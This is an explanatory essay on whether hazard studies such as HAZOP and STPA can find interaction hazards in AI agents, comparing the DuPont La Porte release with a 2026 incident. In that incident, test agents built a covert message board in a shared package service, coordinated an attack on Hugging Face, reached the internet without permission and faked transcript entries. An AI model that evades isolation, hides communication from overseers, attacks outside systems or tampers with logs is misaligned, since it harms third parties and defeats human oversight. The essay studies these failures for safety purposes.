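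Careful reasoning may not protect a user from a feedback loop with a sycophantic chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) modelled a user who always updates beliefs according to the laws of probability. This user could still become confident in a false belief when the chatbot was sycophantic, and the risk increased with the degree of sycophancy. In the model, warning users about sycophancy reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

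### How far loop gain applies to language

Loop gain is easiest to apply to an agent if you count errors instead of measuring their size. Suppose the agent retrieves each wrong record for four later tasks, copies the error in half of them, and stores 60% of the resulting answers. Each wrong record then produces 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2 new ones, so the loop gain is 1.2 and the number of wrong records grows. If a check rejects half of the wrong answers before the agent stores them, the gain falls to 0.6, and one wrong record leads to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 wrong records, including itself.

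In practice, all of these figures vary. The agent retrieves only a few records for each task, so wrong records eventually displace each other. Some errors are also much easier to copy than others. A plausible duty rate may go unnoticed for months, while a misspelled customer name may make the next search fail.

Whether a loop settles also depends on the instruction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, repeatedly fed a model's output back to it and measured how similar in meaning the successive texts were. The texts settled around one meaning when the instruction was to paraphrase, but with the same model their meaning kept shifting when the instruction was to negate. Tacheny notes that the usual mathematical guarantees of stability require conditions that nobody can verify for text. Settling is not necessarily safe, since an agent can settle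 on a wrong duty rate as firmly as on the right one.

Researchers can calculate a loop's behaviour more exactly in restricted cases. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) held the prompt fixed and fed a small model its own output as continuous numbers instead of words. The researchers could then calculate how a tiny change would grow or shrink, and they found both repeating and chaotic behaviour. A working agent chooses separate words, calls tools and adds to its context window at every step, so the calculation does not apply to it directly.

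Historical data can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that new rules were more often associated with failure when they came from records influenced by earlier rules associated with failure. The largest difference was 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could make both old and new rules look bad, and the researchers warn that their figures do not measure growth or show cause and effect.

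Planting an error would give better evidence. The company could make two copies of the assistant, add one false duty rate to the first copy's memory, and give both the same few hundred tasks. The difference in the number of wrong records would show whether that error spreads. The company would need to repeat the test several times because the model's answers vary, and the result might not hold for a different error or after the provider updates the model.

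Breaking the loop may be easier than measuring it. If the assistant could never treat its own past quotes as evidence, it would have to check the official rate every time. This takes an extra search and works only for facts that have a reliable outside source.

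## Connections missing from the design description

A HAZOP team can trace a consequence only along connections it knows about. If a hazard travels by a path missing from the drawings and procedures, the team will stop tracing before it reaches the harm, even if it is willing to go further.

The missing connection may be a physical object, such as a hose left in place after maintenance, or an operation, such as opening a valve that normally stays closed. An inspector who compares the drawing with the plant would find the hose but not the operation, because the operation uses only pipes and valves that are already in the drawing.

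BSI tells teams studying an existing plant to make sure the description includes any modifications. This covers changes made before the study, but not a connection someone makes three years later for a single night.

### The DuPont La Porte release

On 15 November 2014, about 24,000 pounds (11 tonnes) of methyl mercaptan, a toxic and flammable chemical, escaped from an insecticide unit in La Porte, Texas. Three operators and a shift supervisor died inside the manufacturing building. CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) reconstructs the chemical's path.

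The feed line carried liquid methyl mercaptan from a storage tank to the reaction equipment. The vent header was a second set of pipes that collected waste gas from many vessels and took it to an incinerator.

During a shutdown that week, water entered the feed line. In the cold weather, it combined with the methyl mercaptan to form an ice-like solid that blocked the pipe. On 14 November, the unit's engineers asked operators to melt the blockage by running hot water over the outside of the pipe. The liquid in the pipe would expand as it warmed, so the operators opened valves between the feed line and the vent header to give it room.

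The blockage cleared early the next morning, but the workers did not realise it. Liquid methyl mercaptan flowed through the open valves into the vent header, where the pressure rose. Workers were familiar with high pressure in the header and usually responded by draining the liquid onto the floor of the building. They opened the drains, and methyl mercaptan poured out.

The fatal path needed both the drain and the open valves. The liquid would have stayed in pipes that led to the incinerator if there had been no drain. With the valves closed, the drain would have released what staff believed was mostly water, although nobody had ever analysed it.

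These were not the only improvised connections in the unit that year.

| Connection | How it arose | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed air directly to a water valve, bypassing its automatic shut-off | Staff needed water to clean a tank in spring 2014 and never removed the bypass | Held the valve open, so water diluted a raw material when somebody opened a second valve by mistake; this led to the shutdown |
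| Vent header to the building floor | Managers wrote it into the daily instructions, once per shift from January 2014 | Let the header's contents into an enclosed building |
| Feed line to vent header | Operators opened valves while clearing the blockage | Let liquid into pipes meant for gas |
| Methyl mercaptan pumps to nitrogen relief valves at two railcar stations | Staff lined them up while clearing the blockage | Caused a separate release, because the pumps' pressure was higher than the pressure at which the valves opened |

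### What the hazard study considered

DuPont's 2011 hazard study of the unit covered more than a hundred "what if" questions. One was about water entering the feed line. The team correctly predicted that a solid would form and block the pipe, and noted that heating the pipe would clear it. The scenario received the lowest possible ranking for both severity and frequency, so it required no further safeguards.

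According to CSB, the team did not fully analyze the hazards of the blockage, including those of clearing it, or ensure that a safe heating procedure existed. Neither the hazard studies nor the relief valve design documents covered the possibility that someone might connect the pumps to the railcar stations.

A team that follows the blockage through the process reaches "no flow to the reactor" and a loss of production, which sounds harmless. To get further, it has to ask what the people on shift will do about a blocked pipe. This question is useful for any worksheet row that ends in a stoppage, because the repair may create a connection not used in normal operation.

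The case is only indirect evidence about HAZOP, because DuPont's study used "what if" questions rather than guidewords. Applying the guideword AS WELL AS to the gas in the vent header would have produced "liquid in the header", which might have led somebody to ask where the liquid could come from. After the accident, DuPont repeated its studies with a more thorough method. Employees told investigators that the new studies were producing hundreds of action items that nobody had identified before, although the site had done hazard studies for more than 30 years. At least part of the problem was therefore a weak study rather than a limit of the method.

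The hazard study was one of many deficiencies. CSB attributes the release to flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards, and also criticises the ventilation, the gas alarms and the emergency response.

### Connections that arise while an agent runs

Somebody at La Porte had to turn each valve by hand, whereas an AI agent can create connections in seconds as an ordinary part of its work, without anyone having to decide on each one.

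The company assistant's node list has one entry for the web-research sub-agent, but the assistant might start twelve copies of it when busy. Suppose one of them saves its notes in a shared company folder. The following week, the assistant's file search finds those notes during another task, or a colleague's assistant finds them. The list contains the sub-agent and the file search, but the team had no reason to record a connection between them. Text from the public web then reaches an assistant through a tool that the designers may have trusted because it returns only company files.

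A team can look for such paths in advance by listing every place where one node can leave something that another can pick up.

| Shared place | What can write to it | What can read it | What the team may have overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company files | Staff, and sub-agents that save notes | File search, colleagues' assistants | Web text can enter through saved notes |
| Mailbox | Outside senders, and the mail sender, which leaves copies of sent mail | Mail reader | The assistant can read its own earlier claims as evidence |
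| Memory | The model | The model in later sessions | Nothing, if the description already shows memory as a loop |

The list of shared places is much shorter than a list of node pairs, because one place can connect many pairs. However, the team has to recognise each place as somewhere a node can write, which is easy for a folder but harder for a service whose official purpose is something else.

### The message board in OpenAI's test environment

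In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the intended arrangement. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer in the cloud. OpenAI meant most agents to stay isolated from one another and could switch off their internet access. It gave them access to a shared internal package service so they could install software.

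Agents began leaving messages for each other in that service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

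Those 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. The design allowed no pair to communicate, but one shared place where agents could both write and read was enough to connect them all. A team looking for shared places would have had one item to consider, instead of hundreds of thousands of possible connections between pairs.

The board also gave agents a new source of instructions. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

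Suppose a HAZOP team had listed the nodes of the test environment in June.

| Probably on the list | Probably not on the list |
|---|---|
| The models under test | A message board |
| The agents' sandboxes | Links between agents on different tasks |
| The package service | An agent that assigns work to other agents |
| The test's instructions and its automatic scorer | An outside company's application that agents used as a base |
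| OpenAI's official tool for collaboration between agents, switched off | Hugging Face's servers |

The team could have found the first step. Wijk and colleagues understand that the package service was not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart, and a specialist on the team might have known this. Applying the guideword AS WELL AS would then give "the service supplies packages and also carries messages". An earlier board, which appeared in May, did not depend on a security flaw. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents built it with the access the company had given them.

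Judging the consequence would have been harder. The team might have thought "Agents exchange hints, so their test scores are unreliable" described a nuisance, and ranked it as low as DuPont ranked the blocked pipe. The serious harm came from hundreds of agents pooling what they found. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

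At both La Porte and OpenAI, the new connections appeared where the intended route was blocked. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. A team with little time could start with situations in which a person or agent has a job but no permitted way to finish it.

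The figures for the incident are approximate. The researchers believe their data covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and agents also used smaller boards. The researchers relied heavily on AI models to analyse the data and caught those models making mistakes. Such mistakes probably matter more for judgements, such as which agents joined the attack, than for the number of messages.

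### Comparing logs with the description

A company can find some missing connections by recording what its system actually does. It lists the connections that the design description allows, logs the ones that occur, and looks for differences in both directions. A week of logs from the company assistant might give these results:

| Connection | On the description? | Times used | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
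| Model to file search | Yes | 412 | None |
| Sub-agent to shared folder | No | 14 | Review as a change |
| File search to notes saved by a sub-agent | No | 3 | Review first, because web text has already reached another task |
| Sub-agent to mail reader | Yes | 0 | Consider removing |

If the log records only which tool the model called, the three searches that returned a sub-agent's notes look like the other 409. To tell them apart, the software also has to record who wrote each file. The same problem arises with OpenAI's package service. Every agent had permission to use it, so the unplanned connection is visible only if a log shows one agent reading what another wrote.

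Somebody also has to recognise what a difference means. OpenAI's staff noticed signs of the agents' activity several times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board's existence or significance |
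| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found signs of a break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

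Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI puts it more mildly in its technical report, conceding that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Staff at La Porte also had an explanation that made the warning signals seem less urgent. Gas detectors set off 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the accident, but some staff attributed them to the work on the blocked pipe.

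A weekly comparison would also have come too late, because more than 50 agents had joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. OpenAI has since extended automatic monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to more of its tests, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But the company made that estimate after studying the incident in detail, and an unfamiliar kind of connection might take longer to detect.

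Agents may also tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. A log kept by the network or the shared service is safer than one the agent can edit.

### Reviewing new connections as changes

Chemical companies use a procedure called management of change to review new connections. Before anyone alters the process, staff record the technical reason for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has authorised it. DuPont's standards and US regulations required this review before operators heated the pipe or opened the valves, but nobody carried it out. The CSB concludes that an effective review could have identified and controlled the hazards.

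The people at La Porte were trying to restart a stopped unit and may not have thought of opening a valve as changing the plant. A review can also identify a danger without stopping it. Weeks before the accident, employees had started a review to replace the floor drain with a hose to a process vessel. They wrote that draining was "not a good practice" because it could release nitrogen into the building, but the draining continued.

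Reviewing each of an agent's connections separately soon becomes impossible. If the company assistant starts 40 sub-agents a day and each makes five connections, spending ten minutes on every connection would take 33 hours of review each day. The company could instead review each type of connection once. For example, it could allow a research sub-agent to read public web pages and return text to the agent that started it, and have the software block everything else until somebody approves it.

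A rule that is safe when one sub-agent follows it may be unsafe when a thousand do. Each of OpenAI's agents had a legitimate reason to install software, and a reviewer who considered only one of them could reasonably have approved its access to the package service. Reviewers should therefore also ask how many agents will use the same service at once, and whether one agent can read what another leaves there.

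### Removing connections and the need for them

Removing a connection removes the need to monitor it. OpenAI is limiting its research systems to approved outside destinations. It also bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through another service, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those workloads can still use.

For a shared package service, a simple measure would be to give each agent its own copy that no other agent can read. This requires extra storage and maintenance, and it does not suit agents that need to exchange results. Many of the company assistant's connections are what make it useful, so removing connections works best for those that the log comparison shows nobody uses.

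Removing only the known path may not be enough. In early July, OpenAI withdrew the shared credentials, blocked the routes it knew to be vulnerable and erased the first board. Agents had set up a new board by 8 July, a day after testing resumed. They had learned during training that such channels could be useful. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent over one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible.

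Designers can also remove the need for an improvised connection. At La Porte, heaters along the feed line would have kept its contents above 52°F (11°C), so the solid would not have formed and nobody would have needed to open the valves. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards its agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The result of this training is harder to check than a heater, because no test comparable to a thermometer reading can confirm that a model will stop at every impossible task.

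## Whether the limitation is larger for AI agents

Node-by-node study can miss hazards in both plants and agents. The argument that it misses more in agents has five premises:

- More of an agent's nodes affect one another directly.
- The set of nodes changes while the agent works.
- Text can carry almost any influence, whereas a pipe carries a few measurable quantities.
- A general-purpose agent has no precise design intent for each node.
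- Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

Each premise is at least partly true. The limitation is probably larger for a general-purpose agent that exchanges free text and has wide permissions, mainly because of what text can carry and because nobody can define exactly what each node should do. The number of connections matters less than it first appears. Agents have one advantage over plants in that engineers can deliberately cause failures in them thousands of times.

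### Counting the combinations

If a HAZOP team considers 20 deviations at each of a plant's 40 nodes, it reviews 800 single deviations. At five minutes each, the study takes about 67 hours, which is close to the length of real studies.

The 40 nodes form 780 pairs. Each pair allows 20 × 20 = 400 combinations of one deviation from each node, so there are 312,000 combinations. Reviewing them at the same speed would take 26,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time meetings.

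A team can shorten the list by considering only pairs of directly connected nodes. If each node connects to three others, the plant has 60 connections and 24,000 combinations, which take 2,000 hours to review. But this leaves out combinations of distant nodes. At Milford Haven, the shut valve and the weakened flare drum were in different parts of the refinery, so the shorter list could have omitted that combination.

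This shortcut does not work for an agent, because each tool's output enters the context window, where it can affect a later call to any other tool. The table compares the plant with an agent that has 12 tools, again with 20 deviations each.

| | Plant with 40 nodes | Agent with 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Single deviations | 800 | 240 |
| Combinations of two, in any two nodes | 312,000 | 26,400 |
| Combinations of two, in connected nodes only | 24,000 | 26,400 |
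| Combinations of three, in any three nodes | About 79 million | About 1.8 million |

The agent has fewer than a third as many nodes as the plant, but studying it takes slightly more work once the team drops unconnected pairs. Dense connections therefore make an agent hard to study for its size, though they do not make every agent harder to study than every plant.

The order of events adds more possibilities. An agent that makes ten calls with 12 tools can do so in 12¹⁰ ways, or about 62 billion. In a plant, a written procedure usually fixes the order of the steps, and the team can apply the guide words BEFORE and AFTER to each one, but an agent's model chooses the order separately for each task. There are too many sequences to check one by one, though most are pointless or equivalent to one another, so the figure is not an estimate of the number of hazards.

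Shared services such as electricity also connect parts of a plant that no pipe connects. If three such services reach all 40 nodes, every node is indirectly connected to every other. But each service can fail in only a few ways. With five deviations per service, the team has 3 × 5 × 40 = 600 effects to consider, which takes 50 hours.

A team could likewise treat the context window as one shared service with 12 tools attached. The team would then have 12 connections to examine instead of 66 pairs of tools. But it would have difficulty writing a short list of deviations for the window, because the window can contain any text.

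### What text can carry

A pipe mostly affects the next vessel through flow, temperature, pressure and composition. Small changes in these usually have small effects, so a team can discuss "higher temperature" without considering 51°C and 52°C separately. There are exceptions, such as the point at which a reaction runs away, but engineers can often calculate or measure these points.

Text has no comparable scale. "Send the order to the supplier" and "Do not send the order to the supplier" differ by only two words but have opposite effects. A message can also change the receiving agent's goal, whereas a change in temperature cannot change a pump's purpose.

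Bisconti and colleagues describe several ways interactions between agents could go wrong. In "prompt infection", one model's output contains an instruction or bias that the next model accepts as valid, and the effect can spread down the chain. In "semantic drift", agents paraphrase each other until a key term no longer means the same thing to each of them, though a person reading the conversation may not notice. They do not measure how often either happens.

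The best counterargument is that designers can limit what a connection carries. For example, the web-research sub-agent could return an import duty as a number between 0 and 100 with one decimal place, which allows only 1,001 answers, none of which can be an instruction to send a file. The rate could still be wrong, but HAZOP handles that kind of error well.

Fixed fields make the agent more like a plant, but they limit what information can reach the main model. From a number alone, the main model cannot learn that the rate changes next month or that the product has two possible classifications. A company can use fixed fields for routine tasks, but an agent that reads ordinary mail must accept free text somewhere.

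### Nodes that appear during use

Agents can start sub-agents and create new connections as they work, so the node list may be out of date within minutes. In some systems, training determines how the agents are arranged. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) studied such systems and reports three independent runs for each setting, because the systems can settle on different ways of collaborating depending on their training data and chance. A hazard study of one trained version may therefore not apply to the next, even if the designers changed nothing.

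But a new node can belong to an existing type, and a team can review each permitted type once, as the previous section suggested for connections. The premise is therefore strongest for agents that can write and run their own programs or set up their own means of communication, because no fixed list of types covers everything they might build.

### Writing a design intent for a general-purpose agent

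A HAZOP team finds deviations by applying guidewords to a stated intent, but "serves her request" is too vague for this to work well. If the assistant sends a reminder she did not ask for, the team may disagree on whether this is MORE than intended or good service.

The problem is worse for interactions. A team can often judge one tool's output in isolation, for example by checking whether the file search returned the right file. To judge a combination of the file, an earlier message and a stored preference, the team has to know what the agent should do in that situation.

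However, safety does not always require a complete intent. "No salary data goes to anyone outside human resources" is precise even if "serves her request" is not. Software engineers build such conditions into programs as assertions, checks that must hold whenever the program reaches a certain point. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software testers, describes a use of assertions on smart cards that could find 80% to 90% of errors.

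An agent's assertions would probably catch a smaller share of its errors, because many of them break no rule that anyone has thought to write. For example, a polite, well-formatted email containing bad advice would pass. The premise therefore holds for general-purpose agents, but much less so for an agent that only books meeting rooms.

### Copies of one model

The figures on correlated errors in an earlier section support this premise, and Bisconti and colleagues add that a supervising model can have the same biases as the agents it watches. Plants also have common-cause failures, but a plant rarely depends on one component for nearly all its decisions, so the difference is one of degree.

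Shared mistakes also make part of the team's work easier. If a thousand copies misread the same date format, the team needs to find the flaw only once, and the developer can fix it in every copy with one update. A thousand employees would each have their own weaknesses. This premise is therefore better evidence that a hazard is serious than that it is hard to find.

### How combinatorial testing avoids the count

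Software engineers faced the same explosion of combinations long before AI agents existed. One answer is combinatorial testing, which works because a single test covers many combinations at once.

Three permissions that a company can switch on or off are reading private data, reading outside text and sending data outside. Together they have eight possible settings, but four tests are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two permissions.

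| Test | Private data | Outside text | Sending outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array.

The number of tests saved by covering only small combinations grows quickly with the size of the system. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a control panel with 34 switches, which has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, settings. Only 33 tests cover every setting of any three switches, and 85 cover every setting of any four. So few are needed because each test sets all 34 switches at once, which covers one setting of each of the 5,984 groups of three.

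In general, the number of tests is proportional to *vᵗ* log *n*, where *n* is the number of factors, *v* is the number of values each can take, and *t* is the number of factors that must interact to cause a failure. Adding nodes increases *n*, which adds few tests, but raising *t* by one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. The method is therefore practical only if most failures involve only a few factors.

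Evidence from conventional software suggests that they do. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and elsewhere examined reported failures and counted the factors needed to trigger each one. Kuhn and colleagues give these cumulative percentages:

| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
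| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes a failure that occurred when an altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Neither condition alone caused a problem.

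Several accidents and examples from earlier sections fall in the same range. The emailing of a salary list to the wrong Anna Novak required two conditions, the leak of private data through legitimate permissions requires three, and the Torrance explosion required four.

A HAZOP team cannot easily use a covering array, because each test may contain dozens of simultaneous deviations. The team cannot reason reliably about that many in a meeting, and no one would create them in a working plant. Engineers can create them in a simulator or in an agent with simulated tools, so covering arrays could make some interactions easier to find in agents than in plants.

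### Limits of the testing evidence

Testers must judge how many factors to cover in combination. In the table of three permissions, no test has all three switched on, the combination that lets private data leave the company. A different set of four tests would include it, but covering every pair does not guarantee that this combination is tested. According to Kuhn and colleagues, tests that cover only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of a system's faults, or more.

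It is also hard to know when to stop testing larger combinations of factors. *Introduction to Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, 2011) describes a test of how software handles events on a web page, in which a set less than 5% of the size of the full one found all known failures. The sets covering two-factor and three-factor combinations each produced 27 failed tests, while the set covering four-factor combinations produced 72. A tester who stopped as soon as a larger set found nothing new would have stopped too early. Many of the tests did not run, so the counts are only a rough guide.

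The failure data may understate how many factors combine to cause a failure. Developers tend to find and remove simple faults early, so those that remain may take more factors to trigger. Kuhn and colleagues make this point and call the evidence "not conclusive".

Conventional software may also follow the pattern because most of its decisions depend on few variables, a reason that does not apply to language models. The same guide analyses 7,685 decision points in aircraft software, where a condition determines what the program does next. About 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on at most two. If few decisions involve many variables, few failures will either. A language model has no such list of conditions. It calculates each word from everything in its context window, so dozens of details could each contribute a little to a bad decision. Agents may still fail mostly through two or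 three factors, but the NIST data cannot establish this.

Testers also have to choose a few representative values for each factor, preferably no more than eight or ten. This is easy for a switch and manageable for a time of day. If a rule changes at 9:00, for example, they can test just before and just after. For an incoming email, a tester might choose "friendly", "angry" and "contains an instruction", and miss the one phrase that misleads the model.

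### Order and chance

An ordinary covering array does not cover the order of events. Kuhn and colleagues describe a version that does, which NIST developed for devices that people connect in different orders. Twelve events can occur in 479 million orders, but 16 tests are enough to include every relative order of any three events, and 86 tests are enough for any four.

This greatly weakens the argument from 62 billion sequences but does not refute it. Each event occurs exactly once in these tests, while an agent may search its files five times and send two emails. The tester also chooses the order in which to plug in devices, but the model's output determines which tool an agent calls next. A tester could fill the context window with a made-up history of earlier calls, but the agent might never produce that history itself.

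The same model can respond differently to the same input, so one test without harm proves little. If a dangerous combination causes harm in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 59 runs. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing any given failure of this kind, the tester must run each of the switch panel's 33 tests 59 times, for a total of 1,947 runs. If the harm occurs in only 1% of runs, each test must be run 299 times, for a total of 9,867.

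This many runs would be a lot for people to do, but computers can do them quickly. At two minutes a run with ten copies working in parallel, 1,947 runs take about six and a half hours. Chance therefore lengthens the tests, but they remain practical except for very rare failures.

Judging the results is the harder requirement. Somebody has to decide whether each of the 1,947 mails was acceptable, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that generating many tests helps little if nobody knows the correct output. An assertion can check for leaked salaries automatically. If the company instead uses a language model to judge the mails, it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

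### Reruns, logs and permissions

Easy reruns still give AI developers a substantial advantage. They can copy an agent's situation, change one message and run it again, while a refinery cannot repeat an explosion to find out which of four conditions mattered. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the agents to situations where mistakes would do more harm. Simulated mail servers and customers may behave differently from real ones, so some interactions will appear only in the later stages. Tests can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

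Logs help identify the agent and step responsible for a failure, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for doing this. One of them, AgenTracer, uses a model trained on examples that researchers labelled by replaying runs with changes and by deliberately inserting faults. According to the review, existing methods rely mainly on logs and do not explicitly use information about which agents can communicate with each other.

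A complete log contains every message, but a reader may still be unable to tell why an agent took one sentence as an instruction and ignored another. A pressure reading at Torrance needed less interpretation. Logs also cover only what has already happened, while a HAZOP is meant to find hazards before they cause harm.

Removing permissions can reduce the number of possible interactions before a task starts. If the assistant needs only four of its 12 tools, the software can switch off the other eight until the task is finished, whereas a plant cannot disconnect two thirds of its nodes for an afternoon. Switching off eight tools reduces the number of pairs from 66 to 6 and the number of ten-call sequences from 62 billion to about one million.

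The software must identify which four tools the task needs, which is easy for "confirm the delivery date" and hard for "sort out the problem with this supplier". If the model chooses the tools, text from outside the company may influence its choice. Permissions are therefore the most effective reply for agents with well-defined tasks, but a weaker one for the general-purpose agents that people find most useful.

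### How often failures arise between agents

None of these arguments shows how many failures come from interactions. The closest evidence is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examines systems built with seven popular software frameworks for running several agents together. The paper presents a taxonomy of failures called MAST.

The researchers developed the taxonomy by analysing 150 traces, the records of what agents did during a task, with expert annotators. It has 14 types of failure in three categories. The annotators' agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used a language model to apply these labels to a larger collection of 1,642 traces.

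| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task's specification |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent ignores what another agent told it |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent checks the result incorrectly |

The middle row overstates the share of failures that occurred between agents. It includes cases in which an agent's action did not match its own reasoning, which involve only one agent and made up 13.2% of all failures. Without them, the share is 19.1%.

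The other rows may also include interactions. If one agent makes a mistake and another fails to notice it, the failure can count as poor verification even though the mistake passed from one to the other. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes this kind of chain and argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. A fifth is therefore only a rough figure, and the true share could be higher.

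The shares also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier MAST figures, based on just over 200 traces, in which misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9%. The agents used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7, which newer models have since replaced. A failure in MAST usually means that the agents did not complete their task properly, which may be harmless.

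Agents that belong to different owners may fail in other ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. It identifies failures with no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another could have helped. Separation also prevents some failures. For example, agents that each keep their own context cannot lose a shared conversation history.

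MAST does not include process plants, so it cannot show whether interactions cause a larger share of failures in agents than in plants. It suggests that a HAZOP of individual agents would be worthwhile, since many of its recorded failures involve a bad specification or a missing check that a team could find in one node.

Some interactions may also be predictable from how designers arrange the agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group whose agents criticised each other's answers and abandoned a correct minority view. In another group, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier evidence had substance. The paper concludes that predicting the likely type of failure from a system's specification "appears feasible", though its examples are a few case studies. A HAZOP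 team could use these patterns as extra prompts, asking what happens to a lone dissenter in a debate and who checks the evidence in a sequence.

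## Whole-system hazard analysis and its record against HAZOP

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses people want to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them. Leveson, who developed the theory behind it, treats safety as a control problem. On this view, an accident happens when the people and machines controlling a system do not keep it within safe limits, whether or not a component has failed.

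A HAZOP team asks how a node could deviate from its design intent, while an STPA team asks when a control action, such as closing a valve or sending an email, would be unsafe. The action can be unsafe even if everyone follows the design, so STPA readily accommodates hazards like the one at Shell Moerdijk, where a trip worked as designed and trapped the gas. Aircraft, defence and car companies use STPA widely, but process plants still mostly use HAZOP.

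### The four steps

1. Define the purpose. The team lists the losses it wants to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system in which a loss can occur under some conditions.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Arrows pointing down are control actions and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram can include operators, managers and regulators as well as machines.
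3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each action, the team asks in which situations it would lead to a hazard.
4. Identify loss scenarios. The team asks why a controller might take the unsafe action.

The fourth step uses the concept of a process model, a controller's picture of the current state of the system. This may be an operator's mental model or a set of variables in a program. If the model is wrong, a controller can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm. According to Leveson, the model might be wrong because it was flawed from the start, or because the feedback that should correct it is missing, incorrect or late.

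Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, list the four ways in which STPA considers a control action unsafe:

- The controller does not take the action, and this causes a hazard.
- The controller takes the action, and this causes a hazard.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action stops too soon or continues too long.

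The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and John Thomas, claims that these four types of unsafe action cover every case, although it also tells analysts to consider subcategories. Even if the claim is right, the team still has to think of the situations in which each type does harm.

### One action of the company assistant

Suppose a team applies STPA to the company assistant's most consequential action, sending an email. The loss is that a competitor learns the company's confidential prices. The hazard is that the assistant sends information to someone not allowed to have it.

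A simplified control structure has these links:

| Controller | What it controls | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT department | The assistant's permissions | Grants or removes access to a tool | Logs and complaints |
| Employee | The language model | Sets a task, approves or rejects a draft | Drafts and reports of finished work |
| Language model | The mail sender | Sends a mail | Confirmation of delivery |
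| Language model | The web-research sub-agent | Asks a question | An answer |

The team then applies the four types to "send a mail".

| Type | Example of an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The model does not send an order confirmation, and the supplier gives the goods to another customer |
| Taken | The model sends the price list when one of the recipients no longer works for the company |
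| Wrong time or order | The model sends a quote before the sub-agent has returned the import duty |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The model keeps sending a former supplier weekly stock figures after the contract has ended |

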